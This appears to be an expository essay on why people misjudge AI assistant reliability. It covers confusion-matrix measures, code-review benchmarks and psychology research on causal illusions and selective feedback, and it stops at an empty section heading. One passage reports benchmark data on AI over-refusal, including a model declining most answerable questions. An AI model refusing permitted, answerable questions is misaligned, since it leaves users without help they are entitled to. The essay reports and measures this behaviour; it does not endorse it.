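# How users and overseers misjudge AI reliability from remembered successes

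## What an assistant's record consists of and what reliability means

Perceived reliability is a person's estimate of how often a machine handles its cases correctly. People who use or supervise an AI assistant rarely have a full tally, so they base this estimate on the cases they saw and still remember. They then use it to decide whether to act on the assistant's output or check it first. People tend to notice confirmed successes, in which the assistant gave an answer or a warning and they learned that it was right. They don't see errors that nobody discovered, and they easily overlook occasions when the assistant correctly stayed silent. An estimate that relies heavily on confirmed successes can therefore differ greatly from the assistant's actual record.

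Software review is a simple example of the problem. A programmer submits a change to a program (a "pull request" on the hosting site GitHub), and somebody reads it for defects before it is added. AI tools now do a good deal of this reading. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026) reports that the company's own assistant, Copilot, performs more than one in five code reviews on the site. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

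An engineer on such a team might remember several serious bugs that her assistant caught while reviewing a few hundred changes. Today it has raised no objection to a 1,200-line change, and she has twenty minutes. Whether she should use them to read the change depends on how often similar changes have been sound when the assistant raised no objection, and the catches she remembers are almost no evidence of that.

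### The four outcomes

Each review ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the assistant flags the change and whether the change really is defective.

| | Change is defective | Change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant flags it | Hit (a) | False alarm (b) |
| Assistant stays silent | Miss (c) | Correct silence (d) |

A hit becomes a confirmed success once the person learns that the flag was right. The table simplifies real reviews, since a large change can contain several defects and a tool can catch some while missing others, but it still shows which part of a record a published statistic covers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings from the company's review tool as incorrect. Even if every unmarked finding were correct, that figure would only compare a with b, and a tool with the same figure might miss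 one defect in ten or nine in ten. GitHub reported that Copilot comments in 71% of reviews and makes no comments in the other 29%, which gives the size of the two rows but not how each row divides.

The same table fits an assistant that answers questions or declines to. The columns become questions that the available evidence can settle and questions that it cannot. When the evidence is sufficient, answering correctly is a hit and declining is a miss. When it is insufficient, answering is an error and declining is a correct refusal. A false answer to an answerable question also counts as an error, so a full record has to track whether each answer was right as well as whether the assistant should have attempted one.

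The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses "false refusal" for declining an answerable question and "missed refusal" for answering an unanswerable one, so a missed refusal is a wrong answer, not a miss as defined in the table. Its results show why both errors need to be counted. On one of its two test sets, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a missed-refusal rate of only 4.3% but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

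### The basic measures

With N for the total a + b + c + d, the usual measures are these:

- Accuracy = (a + d) / N, the share of all cases that the assistant handles correctly. Reliability, in its plainest sense, is this share for a stated set of tasks.
- Hit rate = a / (a + c), the share of defective changes that the assistant flags. Software researchers call it recall.
- False-alarm rate = b / (b + d), the share of sound changes that the assistant flags.
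- Share of flags that are right = a / (a + b), also known as precision.
- Base rate = (a + c) / N, the share of changes that are defective, whatever the assistant does.
- ΔP = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d), the probability of a defect given a flag minus the probability of a defect given silence.

ΔP ("delta P") comes from the psychology of causal learning, where researchers use the same four cells to study how people judge whether one thing causes another. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* gives the example of someone testing whether a hair product works, who needs to know how hair grows without the product as well as with it. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* gives the formula and credits it to the psychologist Allan. For a review tool, the flag corresponds to the product and the defect to hair growth. A ΔP of 1 means that every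 flagged change is defective and every unflagged change is sound. A ΔP of 0 means that flagged and unflagged changes are equally likely to be defective. ΔP is undefined for an assistant that flags everything, because there are no unflagged changes to compare.

There is a trade-off between precision and recall. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) explains that a system that comments aggressively finds more of the real issues but also produces more false ones, while a cautious system does the reverse. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), the largest current comparison of commercial tools, collected about 500,000 reviewed changes from public projects and counted a suggestion as useful if the developer then acted on it. In spring 2026, the five tools with the best precision scored between 66% and 76%, and the five with the best recall scored between 46% and 50%. So even the tools with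 the best recall missed about half of the issues that developers went on to fix. Most of the benchmark's authors work for the company that maintains it, and two work for vendors whose tools it ranks.

### Two assistants

Suppose two teams each use an assistant on 100 changes, and someone later determines whether each change was defective. The first team's code is in poor shape, and 80 of its changes are defective, compared with 20 of the second team's.

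| | Assistant One | Assistant Two |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (a) | 64 | 16 |
| False alarms (b) | 16 | 4 |
| Misses (c) | 16 | 4 |
| Correct silences (d) | 4 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 92% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of silent cases that are defective | 80% | 5% |
| ΔP | 0 | 0.75 |

Assistant One flags 80% of the defective changes and 80% of the sound ones, so its flags give no information about which changes are defective. Flagging 80% of changes at random would do as well on average, and treating every change as defective would do better, with 80 correct verdicts instead of 68. Yet a team that judged by confirmed successes would rate Assistant One four times as highly as Assistant Two, because it has 64 hits and Assistant Two has 16.

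Adding more statistics does not necessarily help. The two assistants have the same hit rate (recall) and the same share of right flags (precision), so they also have the same F1 score, 0.8. This score, which Zhang and colleagues use as their default, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. None of these measures includes d, the number of correct silences, where the assistants differ most: Assistant One has 4 and Assistant Two has 76. A person who estimated reliability from the share of flags that proved right would put both at 80%, which is 12 points too high for Assistant One and 12 points too low for Assistant Two.

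The base rate causes the trouble, because almost any habit of flagging will produce hits where defects are common. Suppose the assistants swap teams and keep their hit rates and false-alarm rates. Assistant One now scores 16 hits, 64 false alarms, 4 misses and 16 correct silences, and its accuracy drops to 32%. Assistant Two scores 64 hits, 1 false alarm, 16 misses and 19 correct silences, for an accuracy of 83% and a ΔP of about 0.53. Assistant Two's figures have changed too, although the assistant is the same. Real tools would probably not keep the same rates on different code, which makes comparison even harder. Given the same 100 changes, the two assistants always tie on hits, but Assistant One raises more false alarms.

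"Worthless" needs a qualification, because the table treats a flag as a bare yes or no, whereas a real review comment points to a line and describes a fault. If Assistant One's 64 correct flags came with accurate descriptions, they saved somebody work. But the team could not use them to decide which changes to read closely and which to let through, and the engineer with twenty minutes has to make that decision. Under Assistant One, 16 of the 20 unflagged changes were defective, compared with 4 of 80 under Assistant Two.

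Rare defects produce the opposite distortion by making a good tool look unreliable. If one change in 1,000 is defective, and a tool flags 99% of defective changes and only 1% of sound ones, then 100,000 changes will yield 99 hits and 999 false alarms. Only 9% of the flags are right, even though the tool is very good at telling defective changes from sound ones. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba argued that collisions are so uncommon that most collision warnings in cars will be false, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. Drivers who judge a good system by their experience of its alarms may therefore dismiss it.

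At least one real question-answering system closely resembles Assistant One. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 736 questions, each with a set of retrieved documents. The documents supported an answer in 608 cases (82.6%), and in the other 128 the right response was to decline. A system that answered every question would therefore choose correctly between answering and declining 82.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 82.5% when given brief instructions, and it declined almost none of the 128. Its score was that high only because most of the questions were answerable. After training on worked examples of when to answer and when to decline, the models in the study scored between 92.7% and 97.6%. These figures measure only the decision to answer or decline, not whether the answers were correct.

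### Belief, trust and reliance

A person who had seen Assistant Two's whole record might believe that it is 90% accurate. Calibration is how closely that belief matches the true figure of 92%. Trust and reliance are distinct from calibration, but people often cite studies that measure one of the three as evidence about another.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that shaped much of the later work, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They place trust in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to reliance, the actual use of the machine, if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance. For example,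 an operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

People may also have to rely on a system that they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought human instructors more credible than AI systems but relied more on the AI, because it was always available and asking it carried no risk of embarrassment. Such interviews can establish that trust and reliance differ, but not how often. The engineer with twenty minutes may well approve the 1,200 lines unread while thinking the assistant mediocre. An observer who saw only the approval would overestimate her confidence in the assistant, and a questionnaire about her confidence would not have predicted the approval.

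Overtrust is trust higher than the assistant's reliability warrants. Lee and See add a second requirement, which they call resolution, that differences in trust should reflect differences in capability. The person who rates both assistants at 80% does not meet this requirement, because the assistants' accuracy differs by 24 points.

Good reliance requires more than a high rate of correct outcomes. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found no settled way to measure it, but the definition they favour requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who always follows Assistant Two will be right 92 times in 100 without exercising any judgment, and will accept all eight of its errors. Researchers call it automation bias when people let an automated output replace their own checking in this way and so accept its errors or fail to notice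 its omissions.

### Which tasks and which version

An accuracy of 92% describes only the 100 changes it was measured on. The engineer wants to know how likely the next change is to be correct, but that change may be of a different kind, and the assistant may have been updated since the measurement.

Zhang and colleagues found that F1 scores were nearly 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 lines or more than on changes of at most 50 lines. Almost all of the drop came from recall, and it affected the tools uniformly. Engineers may not notice this drop from experience, because the comments they see on large changes are about as useful as those on small ones, even though the tool catches a much smaller share of the issues. They need what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that differs from one function of a system to another.

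The ranking of tools also depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues also scored 11 of the tools against a fixed set of 50 changes in which experts had listed the issues. The two methods agreed fairly well on which tools had the best precision, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). For F1 the correlation was −0.05, so the best tool overall by one method could rank anywhere by the other. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that rankings of AI agents in general also shift with the judge, as well as with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty.

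Some researchers want "reliability" to cover more than the share of cases an AI gets right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to ask whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it withstands small disturbances, whether its stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm those failures do. Its measure of consistency takes the success rate p on each task over repeated runs and averages (2p − 1)² across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth has an accuracy of 90% and a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.64. A user can learn to avoid the task the first agent fails, but the second agent has no such task to avoid, and a tally of successes would not show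 which agent the user has.

Updates can also change a tool's reliability. Zhang and colleagues detected eight abrupt shifts in daily scores across six tools, and five matched the vendors' release notes, several to within a day. For one tool, Qodo, 66% of the data behind its score came from an old version that performed 13 points worse than its replacement, so the combined score understated the new version's performance. Updates can also change the balance between false alarms and missed issues. *OpenCodeReview* reports that the coding tool Claude Code had a precision of 7–8% and a recall of 23–29% with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max, but a precision of 16% and a recall of 13% with the newer Claude 4.8 Opus. (That benchmark uses its own list of issues, and its figures are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.) Someone used to Claude 4.6 Opus would notice that the comments had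 become more accurate and could easily conclude that code without comments was now more likely to be sound, when the tool was in fact missing more issues.

An assistant can start failing on different problems while its average success rate stays the same. Zhang and colleagues built a simple review agent and ran it with three different combinations of underlying models on the 50 expert-labelled changes. Each combination found 48 of the 136 known issues, but not the same 48, and the number found differed on 34 of the 50 changes. An engineer who had learned where the agent tended to fail with one combination would have to start again with the next, and she could not tell this from the overall catch rate.

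## How people weight the four kinds of outcome

Someone who has seen an assistant's hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences still has to combine them into one judgment. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1960s, mostly with the contingency-judgment task. Participants usually judge an invented medicine, but the task uses the same four cells as the review table. They normally learn the true outcome of every case, which users of AI rarely do.

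Lovibond, Chow and Lee (2023) ran a typical version in *How do Participants Interpret Trials from Individual Cells*. Each participant played a doctor deciding whether a drug called Cloveritol helped people recover from a made-up disease. Participants saw one patient at a time. They learned whether the patient had received the drug or no treatment, rated how likely the patient was to recover, and then saw whether the patient had recovered. After 64 patients, they rated the drug on a scale from −100 (it strongly prevented recovery) through 0 (no effect) to 100 (it strongly caused recovery).

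The researchers fixed the counts beforehand. Of every 16 patients, nine took the drug and recovered (cell a), three took it and stayed ill (b), three recovered without it (c), and one went without it and stayed ill (d). Three-quarters of the patients who took the drug recovered, as did three-quarters of those who didn't, so ΔP was zero and the correct rating was 0. The study's two groups gave average ratings of 24 and 30.

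Experimenters can work out how much weight people give to each cell by varying the four counts and seeing how the ratings change. If flags replace the drug and defects replace recovery, a hit is a case where a flag and a defect are both present, and a correct silence is a case where both are absent.

### Which cells count

The idea that people attend mainly to cases where both factors are present goes back to Smedslund (1963). He gave people a pack of 100 cards, each with one letter for a patient's symptom and another for the diagnosis, and asked how useful symptom A was for diagnosing F. He concluded that adults without statistical training, so far as they reasoned statistically at all, tended to rely only on the number of cards that showed both A and F.

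The textbook claim that people judge correlation only by counting joint occurrences (cell a) is too strong. Beyth-Marom (1982), in *Perception of correlation reexamined*, pointed out that Smedslund's instructions told people to concentrate entirely on symptom A and diagnosis F. Participants who counted the cards with both letters were arguably doing what he had asked. Vallée-Tourangeau, Hollingsworth and Murphy (1998), in *‘Attentional Bias’ in correlation judgments?*, repeated his main experiment and found that people clearly distinguished between sets of cases with the same number of joint occurrences but different correlations, which they could not have done by counting cell a alone. Participants did overestimate the number of joint occurrences in two of the five sets.

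Beyth-Marom found the same influence of wording in other early experiments. Jenkins and Ward (1965), like Smedslund in his first experiment, showed people the cases one at a time before asking for a rating. In another 1965 paper, Ward and Jenkins asked how much control cloud seeding had over rainfall, and explained that complete control meant rain whenever you seeded and no rain whenever you did not. That explanation describes cells a and d, and people who saw the cases one by one based their judgments on those cells. Shaklee and Tucker (1980) tried two wordings on the same kind of problem. 23% of people used the correct comparison of two probabilities when the question suggested comparing a with b, and 42% did when they were asked directly how likely the event was under each condition.

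Beyth-Marom asked 273 volunteers, with hardly any guidance, what a strong relationship between two variables means. Only about one in eight picked the correct interpretation from a list of five. Their errors depended heavily on the kind of variable. When the variables were a symptom and a disease, each either present or absent, about a third of the volunteers chose an interpretation that involved only one or two cells. Fewer than 6% did so when the variables were an animal's skin colour (dark or light) and the temperature of its territory (high or low). "No symptom" describes only an absence, whereas "dark" and "light" each name a property. A review tool's flags and the defects they point to are like the symptom and disease, because each is either present or absent.

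Later work replaced Smedslund's all-or-nothing claim with a ranking. Wasserman, Dorner and Kao (1990), in *Contributions of specific cell information to judgments of interevent contingency*, asked college students how important each cell was for judging a drug's possible effect on a skin rash. The students ranked the cells a, b, c, d, from most to least important. The researchers found the same order when they calculated the weights from ratings that other students gave after seeing actual numbers. Some students said that all four cells mattered equally, but their own ratings still followed this order. Asking people how they weigh an assistant's record may therefore be a poor way to find out.

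Kao and Wasserman (1993), in *Assessment of an Information Integration Account of Contingency Judgment*, used only problems in which no relationship existed. The order of importance across the whole group was again a, b, c, d, and individuals treated a as the most important and d as the least. The weights were more uneven when people saw the cases one at a time, as users of an assistant normally do, than when they saw a summary table. The gap between a and d is the best-established part of the ranking. The gap between b and c, which correspond to false alarms and misses, is smaller, and some studies have found none.

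### A weighted tally

*Models of covariation-based causal judgment* (2007), a review and meta-analysis, compared many mathematical models of these judgments.

 
The best fit in that meta-analysis came from a model in which people subtract the disconfirming evidence from the confirming evidence. Cells a and d confirm a relationship, and cells b and c count against it. With a weight w for each cell, the judgment is

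(wa·a + wd·d − wb·b − wc·c) / (wa·a + wb·b + wc·c + wd·d)

The result runs from −1, when all the evidence is against, to 1, when all of it is in favour. If all four weights are equal, it is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 0.36 for Assistant One and 0.84 for Assistant Two. Suppose instead that a person gives the cells weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, chosen only to illustrate the usual order. Assistant One's 64 hits, 16 false alarms, 16 misses and 4 correct silences then give (64 + 1.6 − 12.8 − 9.6) / 88, or 0.49.

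| Weights for a, b, c, d | Assistant One | Assistant Two |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The uneven weights make Assistant One look 75% accurate instead of 68%, and Assistant Two 89% instead of 92%. The gap shrinks from 24 points to about 15. A person who ignored correct silences altogether would see no difference between the assistants, because both have hits, false alarms and misses in the same proportions.

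Under this rule, though, uneven weights of this kind never put Assistant One ahead. A person would have to make another mistake to prefer it, such as comparing the raw numbers of hits. The weights also don't explain why Assistant One scores above zero. Its ΔP is zero, but it scores 0.36 even when every cell counts equally, because it flags most changes and most changes are defective.

### Density effects and the illusion of causality

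Outcome density is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, and cue density is the share in which the supposed cause occurs. For a review tool, these are the base rate of defects and the rate at which the tool flags changes. Raising either one tends to raise people's ratings, even when ΔP stays at zero. Researchers call it an illusion of causality when people see a causal link where ΔP is zero. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* describes an early example, in which Alloy and Abramson asked people how much control pressing a button gave them over a green light. The button did nothing, but people thought they had more control when the light came on often.

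Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, measured both effects in the same 85 people. Each person judged four useless medicines after seeing 40 patients for each. To vary outcome density, the researchers treated half of the patients and let either 8 or 32 of the 40 recover. To vary cue density, they treated either 8 or 32 patients and let half of the 40 recover. The average rating was 25 out of 100 at low density and 44 at high density. Outcome density had the greater influence.

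The weighted tally predicts this difference. With the illustrative weights, raising the outcome density in these experiments moves the judgment from −0.19 to 0.16, while raising the cue density moves it only from −0.10 to 0.07. With equal weights, all four medicines would score zero. So uneven weights can produce density effects that equal weights would not, at least when one of the two densities is 50%.

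Some of the illusion comes from the way researchers measure it. Many experiments, including the one by Shankar and colleagues, use a scale that starts at "no effect", so people who suspect a harmful effect cannot report it and every error pushes the average up. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, showed 119 people a machine with a light. An electric shock followed in 75% of cases, whether the light was on or off. People with a scale from "no effect" to "definitely causes" gave the light an average of 57 out of 100. People who could also answer that the light prevented shocks gave it an average of 39, which is still a large illusion.

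Ng and colleagues then asked participants how many shocks would occur in 100 cases with the light on and in 100 cases with it off. The correct answer was 75 for both. Participants said about 72 with the light on but only 45 with it off, even though they had seen every outcome. An engineer who made the same error about Assistant One would estimate the defect rate among its flagged changes fairly accurately, but would put the rate among unflagged changes far below the true 80%.

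Faulty estimates explain only part of the error. Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003), in *From Covariation to Causation*, attributed the outcome-density effect to misperceptions of the cases and to flaws in experimental procedure. But in a second experiment by Ng and colleagues, with both densities at 50%, people estimated the two shock rates accurately but combined them badly, and still rated the light as a cause.

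People can also raise the cue density themselves. *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment with two fictitious drugs, one of which had a side effect. Participants gave patients the drug without the side effect more often, and those who gave a drug more often were more likely to think it worked. The danger is that frequent use makes a treatment seem effective, which leads people to keep using it.

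### Competing explanations

One explanation for why people give joint presence so much weight is positive testing, the habit of checking a hypothesis by looking at cases in which the supposed cause was present. In *Is the Weighting of Contingency Data Contingent on the Hypothesis Assessed?*, Mandel and Vartanian (2006) asked 20 students whether a virus caused an illness and another 20 whether an antiviral prevented one. They correlated the students' ratings with the number of cases in each cell.

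| Question | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the virus cause the illness? | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Does the antiviral prevent the illness? | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

For the antiviral, cell b contains the people who took it and stayed well. Participants therefore shifted the most weight from joint presence to the cases in which the antiviral seemed to have worked, which are the closest in the experiment to confirmed successes. Cells c and d, where the supposed cause was absent, had little influence on their answers to either question. *Weighting of contingency information in causal judgement* (2009) reported the same reversal, with the usual order a, b, c, d for causes that produce an effect and b, a, d, c for causes that prevent one.

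If positive testing is the reason, expectations should also affect the weights. Levin, Wasserman and Kao (1993), in *Multiple Methods for Examining Biased Information Use in Contingency Judgments*, found that people who expected a positive relationship gave cell a significantly more weight than people who expected a negative one. Goedert, Ellefson and Rehder found that the weights also change with how plausible a cause seems, though positive testing only partly explained this. An engineer who already believes in a review tool might therefore give its hits more weight than a sceptical colleague would after watching the same reviews.

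Associative learning offers a different explanation, in which nobody tests a hypothesis at all. In the best-known model, by Rescorla and Wagner, each cue has a strength that changes after every case:

change in strength = learning rate × (what happened − what all the cues present predicted)

The background situation counts as a cue that is always present. When a treated patient recovers, the drug and the background share the credit, but when an untreated patient recovers, the background gets all of it. Early on, the drug therefore gets too much credit. As cases accumulate, the background comes to predict recovery by itself, and the drug's strength falls towards ΔP, which is zero here.

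The model thus predicts that the illusion will fade with experience. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* tested this by giving one group the conventional 48 cases and another group 288. The longer training did not significantly weaken the illusion. This result is a serious problem for the model and gives little reason to hope that people will correct their view of an assistant simply by using it longer.

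Some people correct their causal illusions, and *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* compared them with people whose illusions persisted. The persistent group tended to underestimate how often the outcome occurred without the supposed cause, and gave that estimate less weight when they judged the cause. When they could choose whether to introduce the cause, they also did so more often, and so saw fewer of the cases without it that could have corrected them.

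Perhaps people perceive the relationship well enough but are too ready to say that one exists. Allan, Hannah and colleagues (2008), in *The Psychophysics of Contingency Assessment*, tested this with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells a strong relationship from a weak one) from criterion (how much evidence they want before saying "strong"). In the basic experiment, participants watched a square and a circle appear together, separately or not at all, 60 times in about 12 seconds, and then called the relationship strong or weak. The researchers repeated this thousands of times with different values of ΔP to estimate both quantities for each person. Outcome density had little effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion. Rewards and penalties for particular answers also shifted the criterion.

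If that holds outside the laboratory, a team with poor code may be as good as any other at noticing whether its tool's flags are informative, but quicker to say that they are. However, the experiments by Allan and colleagues had only a dozen participants in total, most of them graduate students, and watching flashing shapes is very different from reviewing code for months.

People often see the cue and the outcome separately, although all of these accounts assume that they see them together. A manager may know that a tool comments on most changes and that the code has many defects, without ever matching comments to defects. Vogel, Ingendahl and McCaughey (2022) studied such judgments in *Pseudocontingencies*. They showed 50 people a list of whether each patient had received Medicine X or Medicine Y, and later a separate list of which had improved. Each patient had a code such as XHHOI3798V,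 which made it practically impossible to connect the two lists from memory.

The participants nevertheless formed opinions about which medicine worked better, using base rates. When most patients had received X and most had improved, or when few had received X and few had improved, they tended to infer that X helped. Their average estimates of ΔP in these two situations were 0.12 and 0.18, but the true value in both was −0.33, meaning that patients given X improved less often than the others. Vogel and colleagues call this kind of inference a pseudocontingency.

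No single explanation covers all of these results. The participants in *Pseudocontingencies* had no joint cases to weigh, so positive testing of individual cases cannot account for their answers. Base rates do not explain why the weight moves from a to b when the question changes from causing an illness to preventing one. People probably use several methods, depending on what they have seen and what the question is. Positive testing seems the most likely explanation for a user who watches an assistant at work, while inference from base rates seems more likely for an overseer who sees only totals.

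### When uneven weights are reasonable

McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, argue that unequal weights can be reasonable. In their view, participants are trying to work out whether a relationship exists in the wider world, not to summarise the cases in front of them, and some cases are better evidence about that relationship than others.

Their argument rests on a calculation. Suppose that two events each occur in 10% of cases, and that someone wants to know whether they are unrelated or moderately correlated (a correlation of 0.5). Both events will occur in 1% of cases if they are unrelated and in 5.5% if they are correlated, so a case of joint presence is 5.5 times as likely if the correlation is real. Neither event will occur in 81% of cases without the correlation and 85.5% with it, so a case of joint absence is only 1.06 times as likely and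 is almost no evidence either way. A case in which only one of the events occurs is half as likely if the correlation is real, so it is fairly good evidence against a correlation. Joint presence is therefore the strongest evidence, followed by the mixed cases and then joint absence, which is roughly the order found in the experiments.

Joint presence is better evidence than joint absence when the two events are rare enough that their probabilities add up to less than 1, and worse evidence when the probabilities add up to more than 1. McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that most things people have a word for are rare (most things are not red, and most people do not have a fever), so favouring joint presence is a sensible habit that people bring to laboratory experiments.

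On this account, people should favour joint absence once they know that absence is the rare event, which a plain bias would not predict. McKenzie and Mikkelsen first tested this with 160 students, using an unfamiliar gene and personality trait. The share of students who thought that a person with neither was stronger evidence of a link than a person with both was 16% when the gene and trait were rare, and 39% when they were common. Even then, most students still favoured joint presence.

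In a second experiment, with 306 students, familiar events fully reversed the preference for the double "yes". Participants considered whether emotional disturbance was related to dropping out of school, knowing that both were rare. They generally took a disturbed student who had dropped out as the best evidence of a relationship. Some participants saw records that instead listed whether a student was emotionally healthy and whether the student had graduated, so the disturbed dropout appeared as a double "no". Most of them still chose the dropout. When the records described abstract genotypes and personality types, people chose whichever case was listed as a double "yes".

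In *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, Blanco and Matute (2019) asked 65 internet users to test whether a chemical made alien eggs mutate. One group first saw 20 untreated eggs, 14 of which mutated. Everyone then decided whether to spray each of 50 more eggs, 70% of which mutated whether or not they were sprayed. People who had learned to expect a high mutation rate rated the useless chemical's effectiveness at 33 out of 100, compared with 51 for people who had not seen the untreated eggs. Leading people to expect a low rate had the opposite effect. Both effects are in the direction McKenzie and Mikkelsen's theory predicts. Even 33 is well above zero, but the scale probably inflated it, because it started at "not effective at all" and ratings could only err upward.

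This defence works for the second team's review tool. The tool flags 20% of changes and 20% of changes are defective, so the two rates add up to well under 1. A hit is 3 times as likely if flags and defects have a correlation of 0.5 as it is if they have none, while a correct silence is only 1.1 times as likely. For the first team, where both rates are 80%, these ratios are reversed, so correct silences are strong evidence and hits are weak evidence. The defence therefore fails for Assistant One, the tool that seems better than it is when people weight hits heavily.

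With real tools, either hits or correct silences can be the better evidence. GitHub reported that Copilot commented in 71% of reviews. If each of those comments counts as a flag, hits are better evidence than correct silences only when fewer than 29% of changes are defective.

Asking whether flags are informative also differs from asking how reliable the assistant is. A reliability figure counts every case once, however rare, and hits have no bearing on the engineer's question about her unflagged change. A person could weight hits sensibly when judging whether the tool can detect anything, then make a serious mistake by using the same impression to decide whether to read the change.

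Lovibond and colleagues defend participants on other grounds. The formula for ΔP uses the recovery rate of untreated patients to estimate how many treated patients would have recovered without the drug, and participants may not accept that estimate. When the researchers asked why some patients had recovered without the drug, people suggested strong immune systems, milder illness or spontaneous recovery. In a second experiment, 183 people also said whether the same reason explained the recoveries of patients who had taken the drug. When three-quarters of the patients had received the drug, people who mostly credited it rated its effect at 52 on average, while those who mostly credited the other reason rated it at 13. When half of the patients had received it, the averages were 40 and almost exactly 0.

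Someone who believes the untreated patients were unusually healthy has a reason to discount their recoveries, and the "illusion" then looks more like a sound inference from a mistaken assumption. But people gave these explanations after rating the drug, so some may have chosen an explanation to fit their rating.

### From medicines to AI assistants

In the experiments described here, people judged drugs, symptoms, cloud seeding, electric shocks and alien eggs, not AI assistants. Users plausibly give too much weight to an assistant's hits and too little to the times it was right to stay silent, but this is an inference from other topics, and the findings may only partly carry over.

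The most important difference is that a drug might cause a recovery, whereas a flag does not cause a defect. Like the symptom on Smedslund's cards, it is evidence about something already there. The excuse that Lovibond and colleagues offer for medicine is therefore much weaker for a review tool. An untreated patient may have recovered for some special reason, but a defect in an unflagged change is one the tool missed.

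The difference could also lead people to weight cell d more fairly. An untreated patient who stays ill looks like a case in which nothing happened, but a person who learns that the assistant was correctly silent may well give it credit. But silence is still the absence of a flag, and Beyth-Marom's volunteers were much more likely to neglect cells when the variables were simply present or absent.

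Real outcomes are also less clear-cut than laboratory ones. *Bridging the divide* notes that experiments almost always use an outcome that either happens or does not, whereas many real outcomes vary by degree, and that people may not sort such experiences into four cells. For example, a review comment can identify the right line but misdescribe the fault, or a chatbot's answer can be mostly correct. People have to decide whether such a case was a success before they can give it too much or too little weight.

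The size of the effect should also depend heavily on what the assistant does. A chatbot that answers every question and gets 80 of 100 right has no misses and no correct refusals, so only the weights for right and wrong answers matter. With the illustrative weights of 1 and 0.8, a user would judge it to be 83% accurate, an error of only three points. Underweighting correct silences can cause a larger error with a tool like Assistant Two, which is right 92 times in 100, because 76 of those 92 are silences.

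## Which outcomes users and overseers get to see

Unlike most participants in the experiments on weighting, someone who uses an assistant learns the outcomes of only some cases, and those cases are seldom a random sample. Even if she remembers all of these outcomes and weights them properly, she can still misjudge the assistant, because the cases whose outcomes she doesn't learn differ from the others. This problem is called selective feedback.

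### Judging a selection method by the people it selects

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, asked why people trust their own judgment when research kept finding it poor. In some clinical settings, experts remained confident even though their predictions had no validity. Part of the explanation was that making a decision often prevents people from seeing the outcome that would test it. For example, a manager who turns down an applicant never finds out how well that person would have done the job.

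Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 60 of them would do the work well. A manager with no ability to judge applicants picks 20, and on average 12 do well. Her company also trains its new staff, which enables half of the other eight to do well too. She sees 16 successes in 20 hires, a rate of 80%, and concludes that she is good at choosing people. With the same training, 64 of the 80 people she rejected would have succeeded, which is also 80%, but nobody knows this because nobody hired them.

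In this example, a high base rate of able applicants and an effective training programme produced the manager's record. Einhorn and Hogarth's model also includes the selection ratio, the share of applicants she accepts. If her judgment is slightly better than chance, she can raise her visible success rate by hiring only the few people she rates highest, without judging anyone more accurately. In a later review of decision research, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) reported that overconfidence in poor judgment could develop and last under a wide range of conditions in the model. Because the model's outcomes were calculated, they don't measure how often real managers work under those conditions.

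A company that hired only the people an AI tool recommended could likewise be very pleased with a tool that chose at random.

The review also describes a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If better service earns better tips, his predictions will come true whether or not his judgment is good. He could find out by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but he would lose money if his judgment was right. Similarly, a team that wants to know how good its assistant is would have to spend time checking outputs it sees no reason to check.

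*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015), by Hogarth and colleagues, calls a learning environment "kind" if the information people learn from closely matches the situations in which they will use it, and "wicked" if it does not. Experience helps in both, but in a wicked environment it can also make people more confident in false beliefs.

### Filling in missing outcomes

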